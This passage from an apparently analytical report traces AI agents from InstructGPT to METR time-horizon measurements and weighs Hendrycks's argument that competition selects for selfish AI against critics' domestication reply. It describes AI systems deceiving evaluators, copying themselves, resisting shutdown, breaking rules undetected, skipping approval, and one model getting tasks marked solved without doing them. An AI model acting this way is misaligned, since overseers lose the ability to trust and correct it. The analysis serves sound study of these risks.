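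OpenAI compared three sizes of InstructGPT with GPT-3 on prompts from its customers. Contractors who had helped train InstructGPT preferred the answers of its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. InstructGPT also invented information about half as often on tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied. Contractors who had played no part in the training had similar preferences.

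However, the tuning also lowered scores on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, until OpenAI mixed more ordinary text prediction back into the training. A model could therefore become more useful to customers while doing worse on the tests researchers used to measure capability. The small model almost certainly knew less than the large one, but it was more inclined to do what the user asked. In this report's terms, people were rewarding a propensity, and good tuning could make up for a great deal of missing capability in a model with only 1.3 billion parameters.

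This result doesn't mean that size had stopped mattering. The comparison was between a tuned small model and an untuned large one, and a developer could tune the large one too, as OpenAI did. The contractors also rated the answers without having to pay for them.

The prompts are some evidence of early demand. Nearly 46 percent were requests for a piece of writing such as a story, 12 percent were open questions and 11 percent were requests for ideas, and few such requests need a long series of actions. But the prompts came from a test page, because the study excluded data from customers' finished products. They may also understate demand for agents, since people rarely ask a system to book a flight if they know it can only write.

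### The first agents

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which gave ChatGPT some ability to act by letting it look up current information, run calculations and use other companies' services. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT's launch, and that the company would introduce them gradually to study their safety. The Decoder quotes OpenAI as writing that language models with tools "will likely have much greater economic impacts than those without".

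Customers were less enthusiastic. By June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly said that plugins had not yet found a market. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) used ChatGPT's web browsing and code execution every day, but had not kept using any of the plugins from other companies. He quoted Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't will find it hard to steer the model there by chatting. OpenAI dropped plugins in 2024. Customers had wanted some of the new capabilities, but mainly those that improved an answer.

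A week after the plugins announcement, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's new model GPT-4 in a loop. After the user typed in a goal, the program prompted the model for a plan and a next action, such as searching the web or saving a file. It then carried out the action, added the result to the prompt and ran the model again. This was close to the "master" program that Tallinn had described in 2011, and Karnofsky had been right that such a program would be easy to write. Many programmers tried Auto-GPT, but it often repeated the same search or lost track of what it had already done. By default, it waited for the user to approve each action, but it also had a mode that skipped approval, which the instructions described as potentially dangerous.

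In 2024, agents began to improve at programming. In March the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent that could plan a job, edit files, run the code and read the error messages. Cognition reported that Devin resolved about 14 percent of a sample of real problems from open-source projects without help, compared with about 2 percent for the best earlier model.

OpenAI released a preview of its first "reasoning model", o1, in September. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to write out a long chain of working before answering, so that it could abandon one approach and try another. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74 percent on a difficult school mathematics contest, compared with 12 percent for an earlier model, GPT-4o. This is some evidence against Barak's prediction that training on static data would be hard to beat. It also supports Gwern's suggestion that a system does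 better if it can choose how long to keep working. But OpenAI did not disclose how much computing power it had used for reinforcement learning, and o1 still began as a model trained to predict text.

In October the AI company Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which let its model Claude view screenshots, move the cursor, click and type. Claude completed about 15 percent of a set of everyday computer tasks, roughly twice as many as the next-best system, while people complete over 70 percent. Anthropic warned that the feature was error-prone. Karnofsky had expected caution, and the release is evidence against that. But he had far more capable systems in mind, and mistakes in filling out a form do little harm.

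### Why long jobs failed

Brown and colleagues noted in 2020 that reliability limits what people can leave to a model. If a disinformation bot's posts make sense 99 percent of the time, its owner still needs a person to filter out the rest. The problem is worse for an agent, because each step builds on the ones before it. If all n steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of completing them is pⁿ.

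| Success per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps | Longest job with at least even odds | Longest job with at least 90 percent success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 8 percent | 13 steps | 2 steps |
| 99 percent | 61 percent | 68 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.9 percent | 95 percent | 692 steps | 105 steps |

A chatbot that gets one answer in twenty wrong can still be very useful to someone who reads its answers critically. An agent with the same error rate on each step fails at about 92 out of 100 fifty-step jobs. A person can check each step, but this limits the work to the speed of the checking, a point Gwern took from Amdahl's law.

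The formula underestimates the success rate of agents that can notice and repair their mistakes. Suppose an agent goes wrong on 5 percent of steps but catches and fixes four errors out of five. Only 1 percent of steps then end in a lasting error, and the agent's chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8 to 61 percent. Programming was probably an early success partly because a program that crashes produces an error message and the agent can try again, whereas an agent browsing the web gets no error message when a page shows the wrong hotel.

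The formula also assumes that every job is equally hard. An agent that never fails a step on half of its jobs, and fails 10 percent of steps on the other half, has an average success rate of 95 percent per step. The formula predicts that it will finish 8 percent of fifty-step jobs, but it would finish about 50 percent, nearly all of them easy ones. The formula can also be too optimistic, because one error can make others more likely, as when an agent writes a false note to itself early on and keeps relying on it. The number of steps is partly arbitrary, since booking a flight could count as five steps or fifty. Later researchers avoided this problem by measuring the length of task that agents could complete. The calculation helps explain why good chatbots made poor agents, but it is not a reliable forecast for any particular product.

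The way errors compound over many steps may help explain why developers kept investing in agents that customers couldn't yet rely on. Raising a model's success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent per step is hard to notice in a chat, but it cuts an agent's failure rate on a fifty-step job from about 40 percent to about 5 percent. A company that waited for strong demand before building agents could find its rivals already selling better ones. Work on agents could also bring earlier benefits, because training a model to reason or write working code improved its ordinary answers.

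Little of this was selection by customers. Plugins attracted little interest, Auto-GPT was free, and the best computer-using agent failed at most of its test tasks. Developers still made each generation of models more agentic than the last, because they were redesigning their products for buyers they expected to have later. Tallinn had predicted pressure to stop waiting for people, but this had hardly been tested by the end of 2024, since jobs usually went wrong when the person was removed.

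## 2023 to 2026: the argument from natural selection and the reply from domestication

By the end of 2024, AI agents had spread mainly because developers built them, and hardly at all because customers chose them over alternatives. Hendrycks had already argued that this difference matters little, because competition leaves developers so few real choices that natural selection shapes AI even when engineers make every decision. His critics answer that a process directed by people is more like dog breeding, in which human selection has produced some very gentle animals.

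### Lewontin's conditions

The argument's first premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens people's control over the process. The second is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, and that a few careful developers can't prevent this because others will build less altruistic agents that outcompete theirs.

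To show that selection applies to AI at all, he uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970:

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these conditions requires genes, so they can hold for products too. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer an advantage by stopping users from removing it, but people left anyway because it was slow and often failed to display pages properly. Microsoft issued the last version in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

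AI systems easily meet the conditions for natural selection. They differ in their goals and in how well they plan. Even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse the network designs, data and training environments that worked before. Some models gain more users than others. But Hendrycks also lists legal systems, musical genres and car designs as meeting the conditions, so knowing that AI systems meet them tells us very little about which traits will spread. He accepts that the remaining question is how strong selection will be, and expects it to be strong if AI systems change quickly, come in many varieties and face intense competition.

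His appendix gives a stricter version, which follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The trait must help to cause the success, and the variation must carry over "without developmental bias". Developers who push every new model in the same direction introduce this kind of bias, which the second term of the Price equation measures. Selection can still act alongside it, because the stricter conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But the conditions alone do not establish that selection changed AI systems.

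### How competition might weaken control

Hendrycks draws his evidence that competition erodes safety from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself and played better, but nobody could tell from the program why it chose its moves. Language models then gained abilities that their developers had neither planned nor wanted. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users had got it to explain how to build a bomb, although OpenAI had tried to prevent such answers.

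This history shows that developers repeatedly gave up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that unsafe systems beat safe ones, because Deep Blue could not do what ChatGPT does. A better test would compare how two similarly capable systems sell when one is easier to control than the other. The closest case so far is InstructGPT, where people preferred the model that was more likely to follow their instructions.

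Hendrycks ignores the usual distinction between natural and artificial selection because, he argues, people who are nominally in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive rather than what they would ideally want. On this view, a developer who selects AI systems for their sales is carrying out natural selection, and so is nearly the whole industry. Most of the later dispute is about this step in his argument.

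### Do agents with fewer limits win?

Hendrycks expects firms to give their agents goals together with side-constraints, which are limits on how to reach those goals, such as "don't break the law". A less responsible firm might write "don't get caught breaking the law". He argues that this firm's agent will generally do better because it has more options. It can break the law when that helps it reach its goal and obey the law otherwise. The argument has some mathematical support, since the best choice from a larger set is never worse than the best choice from part of that set.

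Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs that each earn $100. On 20 of them, breaking a rule would earn another $500 but carry a 5 percent chance of an $8,000 fine. The expected fine is $400, so each violation gains $100 on average. An agent that breaks the rule all 20 times earns $102,000 on average, compared with $100,000 for one that never does, and that difference could matter in a business with thin margins.

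More options help an agent only if it judges them well. Suppose the chance of a fine is actually 10 percent, so that each violation loses $300 on average. An agent that knows this will obey the law and earn as much as its rival, but one that still believes the chance is 5 percent will break it and end up with $94,000.

Other people also respond to what an agent could do. A bank may pay more for software that can't hide a transaction than for software that merely hasn't hidden one yet. Legislators can also change the payoff, since at the original 5 percent a fine of $10,000 would remove the whole gain. Whether weaker constraints win therefore depends mostly on enforcement and trust, and the answer will probably differ between industries.

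### What "selfish" means here

In Hendrycks's technical sense, behaviour is selfish if it helps an individual's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. The individual need not intend this. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is altruistic as an individual, but its behaviour is selfish in the technical sense because it saves relatives that carry the same genes. An AI system that says "ouch" may last longer because some users feel sorry for it, and Hendrycks counts this as selfish whether or not the system feels anything. He also usually calls AI systems selfish if they help each other but not people.

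Hendrycks points out that selfishness in this sense does not imply a drive for power. An agent might spread further by giving its resources to similar agents, or by sacrificing itself for them. He gives separate reasons to expect AI systems to be disposed to acquire resources. An agent with more money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has more reason to keep it. And of two AI systems, the one that is harder to remove from a company's daily operations will tend to stay, whether or not it wants to, just as many firms still run old payroll software because it is hard to remove.

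Animals also help each other, but Hendrycks thinks the usual reasons they do so would not lead AI systems to help people. Animals that return favours gain from the exchange, but people would have little to offer systems far more capable than themselves. Animals also help their relatives, but AI systems would be much more closely related to each other than to us. Both points concern a future in which AI systems no longer need people. As long as people pay for the computers and decide what runs on them, an AI system's survival depends largely on whether people like it.

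### Cowen's missing model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected to Hendrycks's argument in April 2023 in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog he co-writes. He noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent, and asked why such a claim rested on verbal arguments when biology and economics both have many formal models.

Cowen wanted any model to include people's preferences and their use of contracts. People will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they had already done in preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and most people don't try to hire ruthless assistants. Contracts can help an employer get good work from someone whose effort is hard to observe. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the right contract can in theory achieve the ideal result, for example by having the worker pay the employer a fixed fee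 and keep the remaining profit. A worker who dislikes risk will shirk somewhat. If AI systems shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would select against shirking.

The suggestion about contracts is less convincing than the point about pleasing people, because it assumes an AI system that values its payment and can't simply take it. Hendrycks had partly anticipated the point about pleasing people. An AI system can spread by only appearing useful, and people who reward answers they believe are true also reward false answers that match their mistaken beliefs. Both men therefore expect people to choose among AI systems, at least early on, but they disagree about how well people can see what they are choosing. Cowen was right that words alone can't show which effect is larger.

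### Dogs, cats and degrees of Darwinism

In the longest reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfish AI follows. They accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through his argument. They say he uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts selfishness, which is typical only of selection that nobody directs.

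They borrow a framework from Godfrey-Smith, who treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. A population can be more or less Darwinian depending on, for example, how faithfully its members are copied, and how far their success comes from their own features and not from luck. Empires are a marginal case, because they grow and shrink without clearly reproducing. Most computer viruses are another, because they copy themselves but don't vary. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is far from the typical case in several ways:

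| | Typical evolution in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes by designers |
| Size of the steps | Mostly small | Sometimes a new design from scratch |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including rivals' |
| Selection | Nobody chooses | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

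They consider the last row the most important because, even if all variation were random, an intelligent selector would have a decisive effect on what spreads.

Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider AI systems still fully domesticated, because people decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-5 did not arise from competition among slightly different copies that GPT-4 made of itself.

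Owners often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Dog breeding meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differential fitness, yet it has produced nearly the opposite of selfishness. We therefore can't tell from those conditions whether AI systems will become selfish or obedient.

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, however. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders can also get traits they never wanted. Those who chose pugs for their flat faces ended up with dogs that struggle to breathe. Boudry and Friederich give good reasons to doubt that selfishness will evolve by default, but selecting AI systems for one trait could also produce a harmful one, even under complete human control.

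### Competitive industries that became safer

Hendrycks could reply that a breeder who must win or go bankrupt isn't really free to choose. Boudry and Friederich answer with two other risky technologies. One is aviation, where airlines compete hard for passengers, yet flying has become much safer. Engineers learned more about the physics, regulators raised standards, and passengers avoided airlines they didn't trust. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed failures in Pan Am's security, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

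Nuclear energy became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, including deaths from accidents, although early critics expected competition between providers to weaken safety standards. Some analysts think its safety rules have become excessive.

These cases refute the idea that competition always makes a technology more dangerous, and they suggest when it doesn't. A passenger who picks a careless airline risks her own life, so she has a strong reason to care about safety. Someone who buys electricity can't tell how carefully the power station was run and must rely on regulators. Much of the harm from a reckless AI agent may fall on people other than the firm that buys it, just as a factory's smoke drifts over the next town. Boudry and Friederich's conclusion depends on strict regulation, liability laws and customers who value safety, so they don't claim that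 the market alone would be enough.

They concede that AI has a much wider range of uses than the older technologies, so regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, as they can for a reactor that might lose its coolant. But they argue that a system with many uses will also face many kinds of tests, none of which is likely to favour selfishness. They also concede that engineers understand how a reactor works but often can't explain what a neural network does, but they point out that farmers bred plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Those same farmers, though, sometimes produced potatoes that turned out to be poisonous. A breeder who doesn't understand the mechanism can judge only by results, and may discover rare harmful ones too late.

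### Deception and going feral

A clever enough AI system might work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is nearly circular, because a system that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. They add that in a truly Darwinian version of the argument, deception would have to build up over many generations without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it.

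The charge of circularity seems too strong. If people rate answers partly by how confident they sound, training will favour confident mistakes, even if the model had no prior tendency to deceive. The demand for many generations is a fairer point about evolution, but a dangerous system could also arise in a single training run. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they don't involve natural selection, though they admit that the distinction would be little comfort to the victims.

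Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would go feral if they copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do. If the copies also varied and competed for computing time and money over many generations, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. But they doubt that very intelligent systems would leave their own evolution to chance, since such systems could design their successors deliberately. Deliberate design would be no safer for people, though, if the systems doing it had the wrong goals.

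### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In 2026 the dispute moved to the journal PNAS, where the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about "evolvable AI". They distinguished a breeder scenario, in which people control the evolution of AI systems, from an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody does. The two scenarios correspond closely to domestication and going feral. Boudry replied in a commentary that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat, but that the three had overstated how close it is.

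Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, breeders will have to judge them by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

Simple statistics support them. Suppose testers run a model n times without seeing a catastrophe. The highest failure rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, satisfies

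(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a million times a day could cause 300 catastrophes a day. Dog breeders can also miss a bad temper, but one puppy can bite only a limited number of people, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaw. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is false if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

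In discussing how soon AI might go feral, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so, and others in which they broke into computers and placed copies there. They grant that this is not yet a result of evolution, but say that it opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. That scenario requires copying, but it also requires the copies to survive without help, pass on changes and compete, and a system that copies itself once in a laboratory has not been shown to do any of these.

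Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that society must prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The declaration requires less than that. Judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires at least a rough idea of how likely the damage is, and Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about that likelihood.

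A letter published a week later asked for something regulators could check. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose assessing five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions
- whether it can vary them, for instance by rewriting its code or merging models
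- whether anything selects among the variants, such as test scores, sales or success at evading controls
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers

They would also require developers of high-impact agents to record which versions descend from which. Their thresholds for release forbid agents to obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves unsupervised, and require safeguards such as sandboxed execution, independent logs of risky actions and shutdown tests planned in advance. None of the thresholds sets a limit on heredity or variation. The records would still be valuable, because outsiders trying to distinguish selection from redesign mostly have to guess at descent today.

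### When AI systems design and people select

Cowen had asked for a model that included human choices, and Harris's model of self-designing AI systems, published in April 2026, does include them. It falls between the breeder and ecosystem scenarios, because AI systems design the variants and people still select among them. A program's fitness, f, is the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. Each program m also has a fixed probability Qₙₘ of designing program n as its successor. If yₘ is the quantity of program m, the next generation contains

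yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where the sum is over all programs m. In biology, a later mutation can undo an earlier one. Harris instead assumes that designs branch like a tree and never return to an earlier program, because a self-designing system might produce something quite unlike itself in one step.

Long-run success in the model depends more on a program's descendants than on the program itself. Suppose program A triples in its first generation, but its descendants only replace themselves. Program B and its descendants double every generation. After one generation A leads by 3 to 2, but after ten B leads by 1,024 to 3. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a line of descent its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

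The assumptions so far do not guarantee that average fitness will rise. If every program designs a slightly worse successor, there are no better programs to select, and fitness can fall to zero. The main theorem therefore assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every program produces a locked copy with a probability of at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness as its parent and only ever makes more copies of itself. Under these assumptions, nearly all programs end up close to the highest reachable fitness.

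To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and η is 0.1. Locked copies with fitness above 1.9 multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation. Programs with fitness of 1.9 or less multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs with fitness above 1.9 may multiply by as much as 2, but at least a tenth of their successors are locked copies, so the rest multiply by at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The share of programs outside the group of fit, locked copies therefore shrinks towards zero. The same reasoning works for any threshold between 1.9 and 2.

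The theorem guarantees high fitness, and fitness is whatever people reward. In one version, Harris defines fitness as the sum of real capability and success at deceiving evaluators. If capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 3, the total can approach 13 only if both approach their maximum, so evolution increases both. This can happen without any program having a selfish motive, which is another reason to doubt the charge of circularity.

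But the result depends on Harris's assumptions that deception doesn't affect a program's ability to design capable successors and that it adds to the program's computing power. If evaluators caught most deceptive systems and cut their computing power, deception would reduce fitness, and selection in the same model would work against it. The model therefore leaves the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics open, but it shows that they need to measure whether systems gain more resources through deception than they lose when people notice it.

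High average fitness also does not prevent rare disasters. In a case Harris considers, where a single program can do unlimited harm, expected harm can be enormous even as such programs shrink to a tiny share of the population. This agrees with Müller and colleagues' point about testing. The model does not cover resource acquisition, because in it people keep control of the computing power and no program can take any.

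### Definitions and facts

Some of these disagreements are about words. One is whether to call it natural selection when a developer picks a model. Boudry and Friederich themselves call that dispute merely verbal, and no observation of the AI industry could settle it. Another is whether a deceptive model that emerges from one training run counts as "Darwinian", but the answer doesn't affect how dangerous the model is.

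"Selfish" is a bigger problem, because Hendrycks uses it for anything from a lovable chatbot to a system that seizes power. Ramsey and Tao argue that selfishness is not the source of the danger, and some of Hendrycks's own examples support this. He imagines a powerful AI system that sincerely wants to maximize happiness and concludes that it should replace people with happier machines. This system would be disastrous, though it isn't selfish in the ordinary sense. A program that spreads because it is cute and cheap is selfish in Hendrycks's technical sense but may be harmless.

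The disagreement about how much freedom competition leaves to developers is factual. The comparison with dog breeding holds up if a developer can remove a dangerous trait and keep its customers. If removing the trait loses sales and rivals keep it, Hendrycks is right that the people nominally in charge control little. The answer may well differ from trait to trait, since customers pay for long-horizon planning but have no obvious reason to pay for deception. The two sides could also use evidence to settle whether developers can detect traits they don't want, and how close AI systems are to surviving and evolving without people. Boudry might still disagree with Müller and colleagues even if they agreed on all these facts, because they also differ over how much evidence society should wait for before it acts.

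## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that complete long tasks

AI agents became much more reliable while Hendrycks and his critics argued about what competition would favour. In October 2024, Anthropic's Claude completed about 15 percent of a set of everyday computer tasks. By early 2026, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, estimated that a newer version, Claude Opus 4.6, had roughly even odds of completing a software task that takes a skilled person 12 hours. Companies were now selling AI that could plan long tasks, as the argument from competition predicts. But this would also have happened if developers had become better at building AI, so the trend alone doesn't show that customers' choices made this ability more common.

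### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then has each AI model attempt every task six times with software tools, and fits a curve that relates success to task length.

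The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A higher α means a more able model, and a higher β means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 percent horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At p = 0.8 the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, which makes the 80 percent horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). With α = 6 and β = 0.6, for example, the 50 percent horizon is about 17 hours and the 80 percent horizon about 3.4 hours.

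A time horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR times people who are new to each project, so an employee who already knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

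### From four minutes to more than sixteen hours

METR's estimates for leading models have risen as follows:

| Model | Date | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 hours |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6.5 hours |
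| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

These figures are less precise than they look. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2.3 hours on METR's original tasks and 3.6 hours on the larger set METR adopted in January 2026. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent estimates by up to 20 percent. The table's figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction.

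Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because they cover different periods. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR (2026) recalculated the trend on the larger set of tasks:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
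| 2019 to January 2026 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to January 2026 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 to January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |

If task length starts at 12 hours and doubles every 196 days, it reaches about 44 hours after a year, or roughly one working week. If it doubles every 89 days, it reaches about five working weeks. Press accounts now often use a doubling time of four months, which is between these two and multiplies task length by eight each year.

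Uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks affects the horizons much more than the doubling times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data under several assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is double the true value, every horizon is also doubled, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for instance because METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

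The same proportional increase in time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI, and found that 30-minute tasks are barely more difficult than two-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid climb after GPT-4 was probably easier than the chart suggests. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially.

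### Where the measurements become unreliable

METR expanded its set of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But in February 2026 it reported that even the expanded set was almost too easy to measure the best models, and it now warns that its estimates of how long a task models can complete are unreliable above 16 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person that long. Six attempts at each give only 30 results, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

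With so few long tasks, a little cheating can greatly change the measured time horizon. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes got a task marked as solved without properly doing it. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The first is probably the most relevant to customers, because an agent that fakes a result hasn't done the job.

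Customers may also need agents that succeed much more than half the time. METR's 80 percent horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50 percent horizon. If agents failed at a constant rate per minute of work, as in the earlier calculation with a fixed chance of error per step, the 80 percent horizon would be about a third of the 50 percent one, or nearly four hours. The measured figure is much lower, which fits the results for GPT-5. Agents fail some short tasks that are hard for them and complete some very long ones that are easy for them, so a manager can't tell from a job's length alone whether to delegate it.

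### Benchmarks and real work

METR's tasks have clear goals and results that a program can check, but much paid work has neither. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November 2026, adds longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) relays MIT Technology Review's account of the results. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

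Developers have also begun to publish figures on their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also depended heavily on the kind of work, at 79 percent for monitoring a training run and 35 percent for launching one.

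If the typical task lengths in the two groups are three and six hours, and METR's curve passes through both points, the 50 percent horizon rose from about 54 minutes in March to 2.4 hours in October, doubling every five months. But the 80 percent horizon rose only from about 13 to 17 minutes, because most of the improvement was on longer tasks. This calculation is rough, since it fits a curve to only two points and OpenAI estimated the task lengths instead of timing people. Still, agents can apparently get much better at occasionally completing long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

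The writer Ramez Naam reached a similar figure from the same company's data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible, and at nine minutes at Google. These are 33 and 41 times shorter than the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's data. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, which Naam accepts could account for a factor of up to ten. He is right that a benchmark horizon shouldn't be read as the length of job a company can hand over to an AI agent. But the OpenAI figures don't support the stronger conclusion that progress on real work is slow, unless high reliability is what matters.

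In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them led Epoch's index of general capability.

### Training on finished jobs

Predicting text gives a language model little practice at carrying a job through. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on long tasks. They might give the model a copy of a software project, a computer to work on and a fault to repair. The model makes many attempts, and a program tests each finished result. A simple version gives an attempt a reward R of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Every action in the attempt then becomes more or less likely in proportion to

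R − R̄

where R̄ is the average reward over all the attempts. If 8 attempts in 100 succeed, R̄ is 0.08, so actions in a successful attempt get a push of +0.92 and actions in a failed one get −0.08.

This kind of training works only if the model sometimes succeeds. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes a 200-step job in about one attempt out of 28,000. Developers can start with shorter jobs or reward partial progress, but training on long jobs becomes much cheaper once a model is fairly competent. That may partly explain why agents improved so quickly after years of poor results.

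Newsroom America attributes the gains in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, to reinforcement learning. This counts against Barak's prediction that training on static data would remain hard to beat, at least in those fields. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for work such as choosing a research direction, where the outcome may be unclear for years. METR also found models weakest on such tasks.

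This kind of training selects among ways of behaving within one model. If the model stops to ask for approval and nobody in the simulation answers, the attempt gets no reward, so the model learns to ask less often, even though no customer or engineer wanted that. This would be a correlated response to selection for finished work. Cheating can spread in the same way if the tests accept a fake result.

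The developer sets the scoring rule and can change it before the next training run. It could add a simulated user who answers the model's questions, and deduct points for actions the user did not approve. Anthropic trains Claude to ask for clarification when a task is ambiguous. Customers act more slowly and have to choose between whole products, so they can't keep a model's skill at debugging and reject its habit of deleting files. They still influence training indirectly, since a company that expects to sell programming agents will build programming tasks to train them on.

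### How much autonomy people grant

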